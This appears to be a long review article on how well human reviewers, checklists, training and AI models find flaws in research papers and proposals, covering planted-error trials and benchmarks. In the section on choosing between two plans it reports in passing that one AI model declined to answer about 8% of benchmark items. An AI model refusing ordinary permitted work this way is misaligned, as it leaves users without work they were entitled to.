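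The trial also showed that some questions are much easier to check than others. Two trained assessors scored each paper, and they agreed closely on whether the title named the species (kappa 0.90). But they agreed no better than chance on whether the paper specified the unit of analysis (what counts as one observation, such as an animal or a cage) for at least one test (kappa −0.03). Kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly every paper gets the same answer, so these figures may exaggerate the difference. The unit of analysis matters because researchers who treat 30 mice in three cages as 30 independent observations may mistake a difference between cages for an effect of the drug.

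Guidelines may help authors more while they are still writing. *Enhancing reporting through structure* (2024) compared 17 trial protocols from before the introduction of SPIRIT-based writing templates with 17 from afterwards. The average number of adequately reported items rose from 6.35 to 8.24 out of 10. None of the earlier protocols properly described how the researchers would record harms, but eight of the later ones did. The comparison was not randomised, so something else might have changed between the two periods. But authors who reach a template's heading on concealment and realise that they have no plan for it can still make one, whereas a checklist for a finished paper comes too late for that.

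### An extra reader with one job

Results were better when journals added a person to do the checking. *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* (Blanco, Schroter and colleagues, 2020) randomised 24 reports of trials submitted to *BMJ Open*. For 12 reports, a doctoral student who knew CONSORT well checked eight core items and wrote a list of requests, which the editor sent to the authors with the ordinary reviews.

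The requests were specific. One was to state exactly who was blinded instead of just calling the trial double-blind, and it included an example of good wording. After revision, these manuscripts adequately reported an average of 7.01 of the eight items, compared with 5.68 for the others. After adjustment for how complete the manuscripts were at the start, the difference was 1.43 items (confidence interval 0.31 to 2.58).

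The trial was tiny, and six of the 24 scores are partly guesswork. Editors rejected those six manuscripts, which left no revised versions to assess, so Blanco and colleagues scored each one as eight minus its starting score. But the contrast with the reminder emails, which covered much the same items, is striking. The student definitely read the manuscript with the list in mind, and the authors knew exactly what to add. The student's check took an average of 87 minutes per manuscript, which is a lot to ask of a reviewer who may spend only four hours on the whole paper.

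Cobo, Cortés and colleagues, in *Effect of using reporting guidelines during peer review* (2011), ran a similar trial at *Medicina Clínica*, a Spanish medical journal. According to EASE's short summary of the trial, *Effect of using report guidelines during peer review on final manuscript quality* (2011), additional reviews based on reporting guidelines improved manuscripts moderately, but authors had trouble meeting high methodological standards so late in their research. At that stage, an author can still add a forgotten sentence about randomisation but can't honestly add a sample-size calculation that nobody made.

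An earlier trial at the same journal, reported in *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues, 2007), compared adding a statistical reviewer with giving reviewers a checklist. Every manuscript went to two clinical reviewers. One group had nothing added, one also went to a statistical reviewer, one had clinical reviewers who received a reporting checklist and a letter suggesting that they use it, and one had both additions. Two raters then scored the first and last versions of 115 manuscripts on 36 items, each from 1 to 5.

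Manuscripts improved by 4.5 and 4.7 points in the two groups without a statistical reviewer, and by 9.1 and 11.3 points in the two groups with one. Cobo and colleagues estimated that the statistical reviewer added 5.5 points and the checklist added 0.9, though the checklist's effect could easily be due to chance. Nobody asked the clinical reviewers whether they had used the checklist, so some may not have.

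An effect of 5.5 points is small on a scale from 36 to 180. Even with a statistical reviewer, the average manuscript ended at about 94 points, below the midpoint of 108. Some of the benefit may also have come from having a third reviewer of any kind, since manuscripts without a statistical reviewer had only two.

The description of statistical methods and the clarity of the results improved most, and the score for study design also rose. But the scale rates how well authors describe their research, not how good the research is, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a 2016 meta-analysis of 22 trials.

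The meta-analysis combined this trial with an earlier one and found that adding a statistical reviewer raised the quality scores of final manuscripts by 0.58 standard deviations. If the scores are normally distributed, the average manuscript with such a reviewer would be better than about 72% of those without. Both trials took place at *Medicina Clínica*, so we don't know how well the practice would work at other journals.

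The meta-analysis found no improvement from checklists, but it put two very different trials in this category. In the 2007 trial, reviewers only received a checklist, while in the 2011 trial, someone wrote an additional review based on a guideline. The overall result therefore doesn't show that checking papers against a guideline is useless. Who does the checking, and whether they do it at all, seems to matter more than the list.

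### Training reviewers to find errors

The *BMJ* trial, which planted nine major errors in each of three papers, is the best test of whether training helps reviewers find design flaws. One group attended a full-day workshop on what editors want and how to assess a randomised trial critically. A second group received a package of similar material to study at home, and a third had no training. Schroter and colleagues sent out the second paper two to three months after the training and the third paper about six months later.

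| Group | Major errors found in paper 2 | Major errors found in paper 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Home study | 3.14 (35%) | 3.37 (37%) |
| Workshop | 2.96 (33%) | 3.18 (35%) |
| No training | 2.13 (24%) | 2.71 (30%) |

On the second paper, training helped reviewers find about one more of the nine major errors. On the third, the gap was smaller and no longer statistically significant after adjustment for the reviewers' results on the first paper. The trained reviewers found slightly more errors than before, so the smaller gap doesn't show that they had forgotten what they learned. The untrained group improved more, perhaps through practice or because the third paper's errors were easier for them to spot. Training could still have had a small lasting benefit, but the trial didn't establish one.

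The effect on verdicts lasted longer. Of the reviewers who had studied at home, 91% recommended rejecting the third paper, compared with 74% of untrained reviewers. Because nobody reviewed a sound paper, the training could have made reviewers stricter rather than better at judging papers.

Reviewers' own opinion of the training was a poor guide to its effect. Of those who attended the workshop and answered the question, 81% expected their reviews to improve, but editors who rated the reviews on a five-point scale saw little change. On the second paper, the home-study group scored 2.85 and the untrained group 2.56, a smaller difference than the 0.4 points that Schroter and colleagues had decided in advance would matter to an editor.

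So the same training increased the number of errors found by nearly half while barely changing the rated quality of the reviews. The meta-analysis concluded that training did not improve review reports, but it covered rated quality, rejection rates and time spent, not the number of errors found. It therefore left out the most encouraging result of the *BMJ* trial. The other four training trials had smaller samples. Three tested feedback from editors, and one of those began with 150 reviewers but analysed only 22.

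Longer training might improve reviews more. Schroter and colleagues cite observational research in which reviewers with extended training in epidemiology and statistics wrote better reviews. But people who choose to study statistics for a year may have been more careful readers to begin with.

### Training grant reviewers

In a survey of 57 funding organisations, only 9% of grant reviewers had received formal training, although 64% said they would be interested (cited in Hesselberg, Fostervold and colleagues, 2021, *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review*).

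In *Grant Peer Review* (2015), Sattler, McKnight and colleagues found an apparently large benefit from an 11-minute training video. They randomly assigned 75 public-health professors to watch it or not. The video explained the nine-point NIH scale, including what counts as a minor, moderate or major weakness. The intraclass correlation of scores was 0.89 among those who watched it and 0.61 among those who didn't. Those who watched it also chose the correct score 74% of the time, compared with 35% for the others.

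Participants in the trial by Sattler and colleagues scored four one-sentence descriptions taken from the NIH scale rather than reviewing proposals. One described a strong proposal with at least one moderate weakness, for which the right score is 5. The training video taught participants what the scores mean, which even experienced reviewers needed to learn. It couldn't help them notice a weakness, because the descriptions already included it. Sattler and colleagues say their results are probably a best case.

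Hesselberg and colleagues randomly assigned 42 reviewers of real proposals at Foundation Dam in Norway to receive either general information about the previous round or two individual reports. The individual reports showed how each reviewer's scores compared with the rest of the committee's, so a lenient reviewer could see the problem and correct it. Across 2,398 pairs of reviews, individual feedback did not bring the scores closer together, and agreement remained very low in both groups. The reviewers with general feedback agreed more often about whether a proposal was eligible for funding.

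The second individual report came after reviewers had already done an average of 70% of their work. But even perfectly timed feedback would probably have had little effect, because differences in general strictness explain little of the disagreement between Norwegian reviewers.

Recio-Saucedo and colleagues are more optimistic in their summary, saying that training made reviews more reliable overall. But their evidence on finding errors comes from manuscript review, and for grant review they cite only understanding the scoring system and spending longer on the criteria. Neither is evidence that training helps reviewers find flaws in a proposal.

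### Giving each reader a different fault to look for

Software engineers have tested a more demanding kind of structure on requirements documents. These resemble proposals because they describe what a program should do before anyone writes it, and a mistake at that stage can be expensive later. In *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections*, Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) had 48 graduate students inspect two such documents in teams of three. Some students searched however they liked, some used a general checklist, and others followed a scenario, which is a set of steps and questions for finding one class of fault. Each member of a team using scenarios had a different one.

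The checklist was no better than unguided reading, but teams with scenarios found more faults. Scenario users were better at finding the faults they had been assigned to look for and no worse at finding the rest. This is roughly what pooling should produce, because readers who look for different things should overlap less in what they find. The teams also met to combine their findings, but the meetings produced no net gain. Members discovered some new faults in discussion but failed to pass on others they had found alone.

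Replications gave mixed results for the scenarios. Porter and Votta repeated the experiment with professional developers and again found an advantage. Fusaro, Lanubile and Visaggio (1997), in *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques*, found none, although they agreed that meetings did not help. This difference is not very surprising, because a scenario's usefulness depends on how well its author guessed what might be wrong and on whether people follow it properly. Requirements documents lack many features of a research proposal, such as a hypothesis and a control group.

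### Which help works for which flaw

The table sorts the main comparisons by what the aid covered and what the researchers measured.

| Study | Help given | What it covered | Outcome measured | Result with help v without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chauvin and colleagues | Tool and training for novices | Reporting, switched outcomes | Flaws found | 84% v 19% |
| Schroter and colleagues | Home study or workshop | Design | Flaws found | 3.14 and 2.96 v 2.13 of 9 |
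| Speich and colleagues, trial reports | Reminder to reviewers | Reporting | Completeness | 69.3% v 66.6% |
| Speich and colleagues, protocols | Reminder to reviewers | Reporting | Completeness | 46.1% v 45.6% |
| Hair and colleagues | Checklist for authors | Reporting | Completeness | 1 of 38 items improved |
| Blanco and colleagues | Extra reader | Reporting | Completeness | 7.01 v 5.68 of 8 |
| Cobo and colleagues (2007) | Suggested checklist | Reporting | Rated manuscript quality | 0.9 points higher, not significant |
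| Cobo and colleagues (2007) | Statistical reviewer | Methods and reporting | Rated manuscript quality | 5.5 points higher |
| Schroter and colleagues | Home study or workshop | Design | Rated review quality | 2.85 and 2.72 v 2.56 of 5 |

The evidence is strongest for omissions. A person whose only task is to check a paper against a short list can find most of them, and authors will fill many of the gaps if asked precisely. Simply giving the list to busy reviewers or authors achieves little. A dedicated reader also catches many switched outcomes, which ordinary reviewers rarely mention, probably because finding one means opening a second document.

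There is much less evidence on design flaws. A day's training helped *BMJ* reviewers find one more of nine planted errors, at least for a few months, but they still missed about two thirds. None of these trials gave reviewers a list of questions about validity and then counted the design flaws they found in research proposals. A reader using a reporting checklist would probably notice that the nap proposal doesn't explain its exclusion rule, but could still mark the description of the two rooms as complete.

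## AI models tested on papers with known errors

A list of questions about validity could take a human reviewer hours to work through, but it adds little to the cost of using an AI model. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, single models following nearly 6,000 words of instructions reviewed a paper in about two minutes, at an average cost of 55 cents.

Researchers test AI models much as medical journals tested their reviewers, by planting errors in papers and counting how many the models report. The benchmarks described here, standard tests that others can rerun, all used manuscripts or published papers rather than proposals.

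### How the benchmarks are built

In the medical experiments, people wrote the errors. In most of these benchmarks, an AI model writes them and another model marks the answers.

Litvak worked with Anthropic's model Claude to list 62 kinds of error in experimental psychology, from statistical slips to weak causal inference, and then to plant ten errors in each of ten papers. The models found the first set of errors too easily, so Litvak replaced them with harder ones, often by deleting a clause or a sentence. The final scores therefore depend partly on how hard Litvak chose to make the test.

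*Auditing AI peer reviewers* used 15 recent preprints in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. For each preprint, the researchers made a clean copy and three altered copies. Each altered copy had four errors: one in its citations, one in its numbers, one in its mathematics and one more general error, such as a contradiction between the methods and the results. Each type of error came in subtle, clear and blatant forms. In one subtle case, the abstract gave the top of a range as 0.35 while the body of the paper gave it as 0.34. In a blatant case, the paper described 40% of some models as inadmissible and "the remaining 75%" as fine. One paper had too few equations for mathematical errors, so there were 357 errors in all.

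Three models from different companies then voted on whether each review had identified each error. One of the researchers judged 132 of these cases, all from one paper, without seeing the votes, and agreed with the models on 127. In the other five, the models decided that the review had identified the error and the researcher disagreed, so the votes may slightly overstate how many errors the reviews found.

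Changes made to plant errors in a paper don't always create real errors. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers from eight fields, including econometrics and genomics, and checked a sample of 40 by hand. They judged 33 to be real errors, five to be ambiguous and two not to be errors. If that sample is typical, even a perfect reviewer would score well below 100%.

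### How many errors the models find

In *FLAWS* (late 2025), Xi, Rao and colleagues took papers accepted at a machine-learning conference and planted one error in each that undermined a main claim. They tested five models on 713 altered papers and let each model name up to ten suspect passages per paper. OpenAI's GPT-5 did best, finding 39.1% of the errors, or 19.2% if only its first three passages counted.

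These errors were unusually hard to find. Xi and colleagues used GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to write them, then threw out any that the same model rated as easy or found when it reread the altered paper. They kept only 7% of GPT-5's errors and 39% of Gemini's. The filtering also put those two models at a disadvantage in the test. Gemini had already missed 448 of the 713 errors once, which may partly explain why it came last, with 19.8%.

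By mid-2026, the best systems were finding about 70% of the errors in several benchmarks. GPT-5.5, for example, caught 71 of the 100 errors in Litvak's benchmark. The table shows some of the systems tested, and its last column is calculated from Litvak's counts.

| System | Errors caught (of 100) | Comments on the ten papers | Comments per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | 7.2 |
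| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 | 10.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59 | 310 | 5.3 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 52 | 227 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | 4.8 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | 4.2 |

Systems that made more comments generally caught more errors. GPT-5.5 made about 51 comments per paper, far more than any human reviewer would write. Claude Opus 4.8 caught fewer errors than the older Opus 4.6, but it also made fewer comments. The test included only 100 errors, so the difference between the two Opus models could be due to chance.

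Reviewer3, a commercial tool, also did badly in the benchmark by Nguyen and colleagues, where it caught 26.5%. They point out that it gives authors a short list of the most important problems, so its low score may partly reflect how much it reports rather than how much it could find. Greenhalgh raised the same objection about human reviewers.

OpenAIReview, an open-source program running GPT-5.5, caught 71.6% of the errors, the best result in that benchmark. The program reads a paper one passage at a time while keeping a running summary of the paper's definitions and claims. GPT-5.5 caught 59.8% when it simply read the whole paper and listed the problems.

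OpenAIReview did best on flaws in experimental design or analysis, catching 85.2% of them, and worst on small changes to equations and numbers, catching 47.3%. The higher figure may overstate how well AI models can check real experiments. When someone alters one passage of a finished paper, the rest often still describes the original design, so a model can detect the discrepancy without understanding why the new design is bad. Researchers who make a real design mistake usually describe the design the same way throughout. Xi and colleagues let the model that altered the papers edit several passages to keep each paper consistent, which may be another reason their errors were harder to find.

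The rise from 39% to about 70% therefore reflects easier errors as well as better models. The newest models in these benchmarks date from the first half of 2026, and Litvak notes several upgrades since then, so the best current rates are probably higher.

### Errors that nobody planted

Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, tested ten models on 91 real errors, rather than planted ones, in 83 papers. Each paper's authors had acknowledged the errors through a correction, a retraction or a public reply to a critic. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors on average.

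o3's results varied widely by type of error. Son and colleagues counted an error as found if o3 reported it in any of four attempts. By that measure, o3 found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated images, which made up 27 of the 91 errors. In a single attempt, it found an average of 34.6% of the 48 errors that a reader could find without the figures.

Real errors like these are probably harder to find than average, because the authors missed them and, in the journal articles, so did the reviewers. But o3 dates from April 2025, so its score is weak evidence of what current models would find.

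### What the instructions change

A model asked to review a paper has to decide what the review should contain. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* shows how much the results depend on that decision. The researchers gave the same models three prompts. The first was one sentence asking for a journal reviewer's report. The second, at 471 words, listed four things to check (citations, numbers, mathematics and logical consistency) with brief examples. The third gave nearly 6,000 words of detailed instructions for checking those four things. The results for astrophysics are below.

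| Model | Errors found: one sentence | Errors found: short list | Errors found: full instructions | False alarms: one sentence | False alarms: short list | False alarms: full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 20.9% | 37.3% | 7.0% | 27.3% | 5.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 52.5% | 53.3% | 1.0% | 19.3% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 68.9% | 61.3% | 8.7% | 17.1% | 3.4% |

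Gemini found three times as many errors with the full instructions as with a one-sentence prompt. Its detection rate for errors in mathematics rose from 2.4% to 45.2%. The model could evidently find many of these errors, but asking it for a review wasn't enough to make it look for them or report them. GPT-5.5 hardly improved on astrophysics, perhaps because it was already checking most of what the full instructions asked for, but its detection rate on the machine-learning papers rose from 63.9% to 81.1%.

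For Claude, the short list worked almost as well as the full instructions, so most of the benefit came from knowing what to look for. But on the astrophysics papers, the short list produced many more false alarms, mostly about mathematics. The full instructions' extra 5,500 words seem to have made the models' objections more accurate there. On the machine-learning papers, false-alarm rates were similar with both prompts.

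Other researchers had seen the effect of instructions in weaker models. In 2023, Liu and Shah planted one error in each of 13 short papers, and GPT-4 found seven of them, according to *The role of large language models in the peer-review process*. Xi and colleagues note that GPT-4 did worse when Liu and Shah asked it for a general review instead of asking it to look for errors. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, tested two older open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 145 planted errors. The models found 12.1% of the errors with an ordinary review prompt and 22.2% when also told to cross-check the paper's claims against its results, tables and figures. Giving them the figures lowered the detection rate, even though some errors were mismatches between the text and a figure.

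The most discouraging result also comes from ordinary review prompts. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, altered 133 papers so that the results no longer supported the conclusions. In one, a claim that a system beat certain rivals became a claim that it beat all existing ones. They also made copies with harmless changes to spelling, grammar or layout. Twelve AI reviewers showed no significant difference in scores, tone or attention to soundness between the papers with broken logic and those with harmless changes.

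This doesn't show that the models missed the flaws, because Dycke and Gurevych measured changes in the review as a whole and didn't count how often it mentioned the flaw. To test their method, they simulated a good reviewer by paraphrasing the review of the original paper, adding a comment about the planted flaw and lowering the score. The method detected the difference, but the simulated reviewer kept the rest of its review the same. The models' reviews made substantially different points even after harmless edits, overlapping by only 27% to 57%, so one extra sentence about a flaw could easily go undetected. The study also used older models, such as GPT-4.1. Still, an editor who asked for an ordinary review and read only the score would have had no warning of the flaw.

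### Running code and reading the cited papers

Some errors are easier to find with tools. A program can reliably add up a column of numbers, and a reader who opens a cited paper can see whether it supports the claim. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* tested systems that can do both. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses the same Claude Opus 4.7 model as the plain version but can also run programs and download papers. Skepthical, which the researchers built, combines models from three companies. It always runs calculations on the numbers and mathematics it selects and tries to retrieve the papers behind the most important citations. The table gives detection rates on astrophysics papers, where the first three systems were given full instructions.

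| Type of error | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | GPT-5.5 | Skepthical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 20.9% | 26.7% | 18.2% | 46.7% |
| Numbers | 79.1% | 91.1% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Mathematics | 55.0% | 71.4% | 75.6% | 73.8% |
| General | 58.1% | 55.6% | 72.7% | 82.2% |
| All | 53.3% | 61.0% | 61.3% | 70.6% |

Running code helped Claude find numerical and mathematical errors, but only when it had detailed instructions. With the one-sentence prompt, Claude Code wrote no programs and found 28.8% of the errors, while the plain model found 36.7%. On the machine-learning papers, which contain fewer equations, running code made no measurable difference even with full instructions.

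Citation errors were the hardest type for all four systems in the table. In one astrophysics paper, the researchers changed "as observed in giant molecular clouds" to a statement that simulations predicted the result. The cited paper contains only observations, but a reader can't tell that from the altered paper alone. Skepthical caught far more of these errors than any other system because it read the cited papers, which Claude Code could also have downloaded but never did.

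Retrieval gave no advantage in machine learning. Skepthical caught 53.3% of the citation errors, while Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each caught 57.8% without opening any cited paper. Their knowledge seems stronger in this field than in others, and more of the errors, such as crediting a famous method to the wrong paper, could be caught with general knowledge. Retrieval should therefore matter most in fields where a model's knowledge is weakest. It also helps only with claims that the system selects for checking, and Skepthical missed citation errors mainly because it hadn't selected the claims.

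Overall, Skepthical's 70.6% was not significantly better than the 68.9% for GPT-5.5 with the short list, which cost much less. False alarms made up 2.8% of Skepthical's objections, compared with 17.1% of GPT-5.5's.

### False alarms on full papers

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* measured false-alarm rates on the clean copies. One model picked out the definite objections in each review, leaving aside tentative or debatable ones, and other models judged whether each was clearly false. Every system in the main comparison except two small open-weight models had a false-alarm rate below 9% on astrophysics papers. Rates varied more on machine learning papers, where Gemini with full instructions reached 22.7%.

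Mathematical objections were much less reliable than the rest. Across the stronger systems, 30% of mathematical objections were false on astrophysics papers and 67% on machine learning papers, compared with 3% of general objections.

These rates are less certain than the detection rates. A model can check a review against the list of known errors, but there is no such list of what is right in a paper. The judges' votes on general objections correlated with one another at only 0.32 to 0.58, compared with at least 0.90 for detections, and nobody checked the false-alarm verdicts by hand. Skepthical may also have had an advantage, because the researchers used its own mathematics module to judge all the mathematical objections.

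Son and colleagues counted in the opposite way and got a far worse result. They treated every objection that wasn't on their list of acknowledged errors as a false alarm, and by that rule only 6.1% of o3's objections were correct. The rule can undercount correct objections, because a paper with one acknowledged error may contain others. But when experts examined o3's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's objections to a few of the papers, they found only one unlisted error, a mistaken unit. So much of the difference from the 2026 rates is probably real, although the counting rules account for some of it.

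Even a low rate of false alarms can mean a lot of work for authors or editors. In Litvak's benchmark, about 440 of GPT-5.5's comments on the ten papers didn't match a planted error. Some must have been valid criticisms of the original papers. But if 10% were false alarms, someone would still have to investigate and dismiss more than four per paper.

Nguyen and colleagues put a version of OpenAIReview online and analysed 1,360 reviews. Users liked 407 comments and disliked 283. A model, whose labels the researchers spot-checked, classed 39% of the disliked comments as false alarms and 17% as trivial points. Users voted on only 2.5% of the comments, so the votes don't show how common these problems are overall.

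### Combining several models

Pooling reviews from different models catches many more errors than using a single model. Together, all the systems in Litvak's benchmark caught 93 of the 100 errors, compared with 71 for the best one. Refine.ink, a commercial service that costs about $50 per paper, added more to the total than any other system, although it ranked in the middle on its own. In the benchmark by Nguyen and colleagues, six models running in OpenAIReview caught a combined 83.3% of errors, compared with 71.6% for GPT-5.5.

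The models still miss many of the same errors. Litvak's eleven systems all missed the same seven errors out of 100. If they had missed errors independently, the chance of all eleven missing a given error would have been about one in 6,500. The six models in the other benchmark together caught 83% of the errors, but would have caught about 99% if their misses had been independent. As with human reviewers, some errors are much harder to find than others.

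Pooling comments also creates much more to read. The eleven systems made 3,641 comments on Litvak's ten papers, or about 364 per paper. Many would be duplicates, which a program could merge, but someone would still have to check the rest.

The benefit of running one model several times is less clear. Litvak ran the general-purpose models on the papers three times and found no additional errors. Son and colleagues found that the share of errors caught by o3 rose from 18.4% in one attempt to 37.8% in four. (The 18.4% is calculated slightly differently from the 21.1% average.) Even this gain was smaller than expected if o3 had an equal chance of catching every error on each attempt, in which case four attempts would have caught about 56%. The two results may differ because o3 was working near the limit of its ability and caught some errors by chance, while the newer models caught each error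 every time or not at all. Litvak also suggests that a setting that makes the models' answers more varied might have changed the result.

### Missing information

All seven errors that every system in Litvak's benchmark missed were omissions. For one of them, Litvak deleted a paper's statements about preregistration (publishing the study plan in advance) and its assurance that it reported all measures, manipulations and exclusions. Without these statements, readers can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked.

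Omissions are hard to catch because a missing sentence leaves nothing to compare, whereas a wrong number conflicts with something else in the paper. Litvak connects this to AbsenceBench, a 2025 benchmark in which models did badly at identifying deleted passages even when given both the original and the shortened document.

Litvak does not give a separate detection rate for omissions, so we can't tell how many the systems caught. They must have caught some, because the first deletions were more useful than inserted mistakes for separating good systems from bad.

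Deleting a qualification can also make a statement about another paper false. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* included such deletions among its subtle citation errors. On astrophysics, the ten stronger systems caught an average of only 8.7% of the subtle citation errors.

A checklist may help reviewers find omissions, as it did for the novices who used COBPeer, and a model could use the same one. Deciding which omissions matter would be harder, since those novices also raised many false alarms.

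### Why these rates can't be set beside the human ones

There is no single AI detection rate to compare with the 25% to 35% that human reviewers typically managed in the planted-error experiments. GPT-5.5 caught 71%, but a small model trained specifically to find errors caught far fewer. That model was released with PaperAudit-Bench, an earlier benchmark of errors planted in machine-learning papers. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, it caught 2.3% of the errors in astrophysics and 2.8% in machine learning, the field its own benchmark covers.

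The errors were also different. Reviewers for the *BMJ* were looking for flaws such as biased randomisation, while the models' totals include misspelled words and changed decimals. Catching these can raise a model's score without making its review more useful. On astrophysics papers, the ten stronger systems caught 53.5% of the subtle general errors, such as typos, but only 41.0% of the supposedly clearer ones, such as references to evidence that didn't exist.

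The medical reviewers and the models read papers from different fields and had different tasks. Most of the medical reviewers were writing an ordinary report for an editor and could stop once they had given enough reasons to reject the paper. Many of the models were told to list every problem, and neither time nor fatigue limited them. The one-sentence prompt is closer to what the medical reviewers received, and with it the three main models scored between 11.9% and 60.5% on astrophysics.

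No published study seems to have given people and current models the same altered papers, which a fair comparison would require. A few have given them the same unaltered papers. In *AI as a peer reviewer*, raters who didn't know who wrote each review scored 41 AI reviews and 77 human ones of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal. The AI reviews averaged a total of 13.2 points, compared with 11.4 for the human ones, across seven qualities such as focus, precision and politeness. That isn't evidence that the AI reviews found more errors, since quality ratings hardly changed in the *BMJ* trial when training helped reviewers find more.

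Alharbi compared overall scores on 165 conference submissions. Human reviewers gave the clear rejections an average of 3.4 out of 10 and the clear acceptances 6.8. The two AI models, reading only the text, scored every group between 7.0 and 7.2, so these older models could hardly tell good papers from bad. The study doesn't show whether people would have found more of the planted errors than the models did, because only the models saw the versions containing them.

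Nguyen and colleagues compared where people and AI systems raised concerns in 70 machine-learning papers. On average, both commented on about seven of the same paragraphs per paper. The AI systems commented on about 15 places that the human reviewers didn't, and the human reviewers raised about nine concerns that the AI systems didn't. People wrote 39% of all comments but 80% of those about the paper as a whole, such as whether its idea was new. Nobody checked which comments were correct.

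## AI models tested on proposals with one hidden flaw

Errors planted in finished papers often contradict the rest of the text, so a model can catch them without understanding experimental design. Two benchmarks from 2026 use proposals to test whether models can judge the design itself. In one, the model picks the sounder of two nearly identical plans, and in the other, it judges whether a single plan is good enough to carry out.

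### How to build a flawed twin

Ebadian and colleagues built their first benchmark, Tampered ML, from 981 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences had selected for talks or other special attention. For each paper, a model extracted the facts about an important experiment, such as its data, controls and measurements, and marked anything the paper left unspecified. It then rewrote those facts as a proposal, typically about 1,050 words long.

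Next, the model planned a single flaw and edited the proposal to include it. The median edit changed 2% of the text, or about 21 words. Automatic checks removed a pair if the edit didn't change the experiment that researchers would run, if nobody could spot the problem without the original paper, or if odd wording revealed the edit. Ebadian and colleagues also dropped pairs that were easy for some models, which left 1,858.

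The human checkers practiced on an example in which one of the two plans tunes a model's settings directly on the test set. Researchers keep a test set aside to estimate how well a model will do on new data. If they try many settings and keep the one with the best test score, that score is partly luck and will be too high. The example also had a decoy, a phrase about following best practices that sounded rigorous but changed nothing.

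This type of flaw, called data leakage, accounts for 2.8% of the pairs in the benchmark, compared with 20.5% for confounded comparisons. The table describes six of the eight types and gives an invented example of each for the nap study.

| Type of flaw | What the edit does | Version in the nap study |
|---|---|---|
| Confounded comparison | Changes a second factor along with the intended one | Nappers take the test in a quieter room |
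| Blocked mechanism | Removes the situation in which the effect could appear | The words are so easy that nobody forgets any |
| Measurement mismatch | Measures something other than what the claim is about | Students rate how alert they feel |
| Unfair comparison | Gives one condition an advantage | Nappers get ten extra minutes to study |
| Unmet theoretical prerequisite | Breaks an assumption that the theory or analysis needs | Students work in pairs, but the analysis treats them as independent |
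| Data leakage | Uses information that should not be available | The team picks its exclusion rule after seeing the scores |

### Choosing between two plans

The model receives the hypothesis and both plans and has to pick the more methodologically sound plan. The prompt doesn't mention tampering. Each pair appears twice, with the order swapped, and the model gets credit only if it picks the original both times. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time, and a model that always picked the first plan would score zero.

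Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%. Claude Fable 5 declined to answer about 8% of the pairs and scored 79.6% on the rest. The older Opus 4.6 scored 43%, although it had planned and written the flaws itself.

Many of these errors depended on the order of the plans. Opus 4.6 picked the original in about 66% of individual presentations, but it did so in both orders for only 43% of pairs. It must therefore have changed its answer on about 46% of pairs when the order was swapped, and been wrong both times on only 11%. Opus 5 changed its answer much less often, but it also got most of the pairs it failed right in one order.

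Ebadian and colleagues had another model check the reasoning in 8,781 cases where a model chose correctly in only one order. In 85.5% of them, the reasoning behind the correct choice identified the planted flaw exactly, so luck doesn't explain most of these choices. A model could often explain what was wrong with a plan and still prefer that plan when the order changed. For example, one flawed plan left certain failures out of a win rate. The model wrote that this "raises a red flag" when the original plan came first, but when the original came second, it praised the same exclusion because it "isolates the oversight interaction".

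When a model was right only once, the original had usually come first. Ebadian and colleagues don't have a clear explanation for this.

### Why models preferred the flawed plan

The models made some recurring mistakes in their reasoning. Some mistook detail for rigour. One model identified an information leak in a flawed plan but excused it because the plan disclosed it, which the model treated as better than leaving the procedure unspecified. Others preferred a flawed design because it followed common practice in the field, or because it matched their incorrect recall of the original paper.

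Models also repeated the flawed plan's justification. Suppose the nap proposal originally had every student take the test in the same room, and someone changed it to say, "To avoid distracting students with new surroundings, each will take the test where they spent the afternoon." This creates the confound, but it sounds like a precaution. A reviewer who only checks that each choice has a reason will give the proposal credit for it. To catch the flaw, the reviewer has to work out how the choice affects the comparison.

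People may be persuaded in the same way. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), experts compared research proposals written by AI models, and their ratings of overall quality closely tracked how specific the proposals were. When two systems had similar ratings, the experts preferred the longer proposal 53% to 59% of the time, depending on the criterion. A detailed plan is often better, so this preference isn't necessarily a mistake, but in Tampered ML the extra detail can be the flaw.

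These examples don't show how common each mistake is, and the reasoning a model writes down may not be what determined its choice. Changing the prompt is a better test.

### Telling models what to look for

Ebadian and colleagues tried several prompts on 896 harder pairs of plans, which at least one of three strong models had gotten wrong. (The counts in their validation table imply 895.) Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both did better when told that one plan contained a deliberate flaw and asked which one. Naming the type of flaw produced the largest further gain. Giving the models separate written critiques of each plan, sorted by severity, also helped, even without mention of tampering.

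This suggests that the models often knew enough to recognise a flaw but didn't search for it or give it enough weight. Part of the gain may be due to chance, because Opus 4.7 and Gemini were two of the three models whose failures defined the harder set. A model that failed a pair by bad luck will tend to do better on a second attempt with any prompt. But that wouldn't explain why naming the type of flaw helped more than saying only that there was one.

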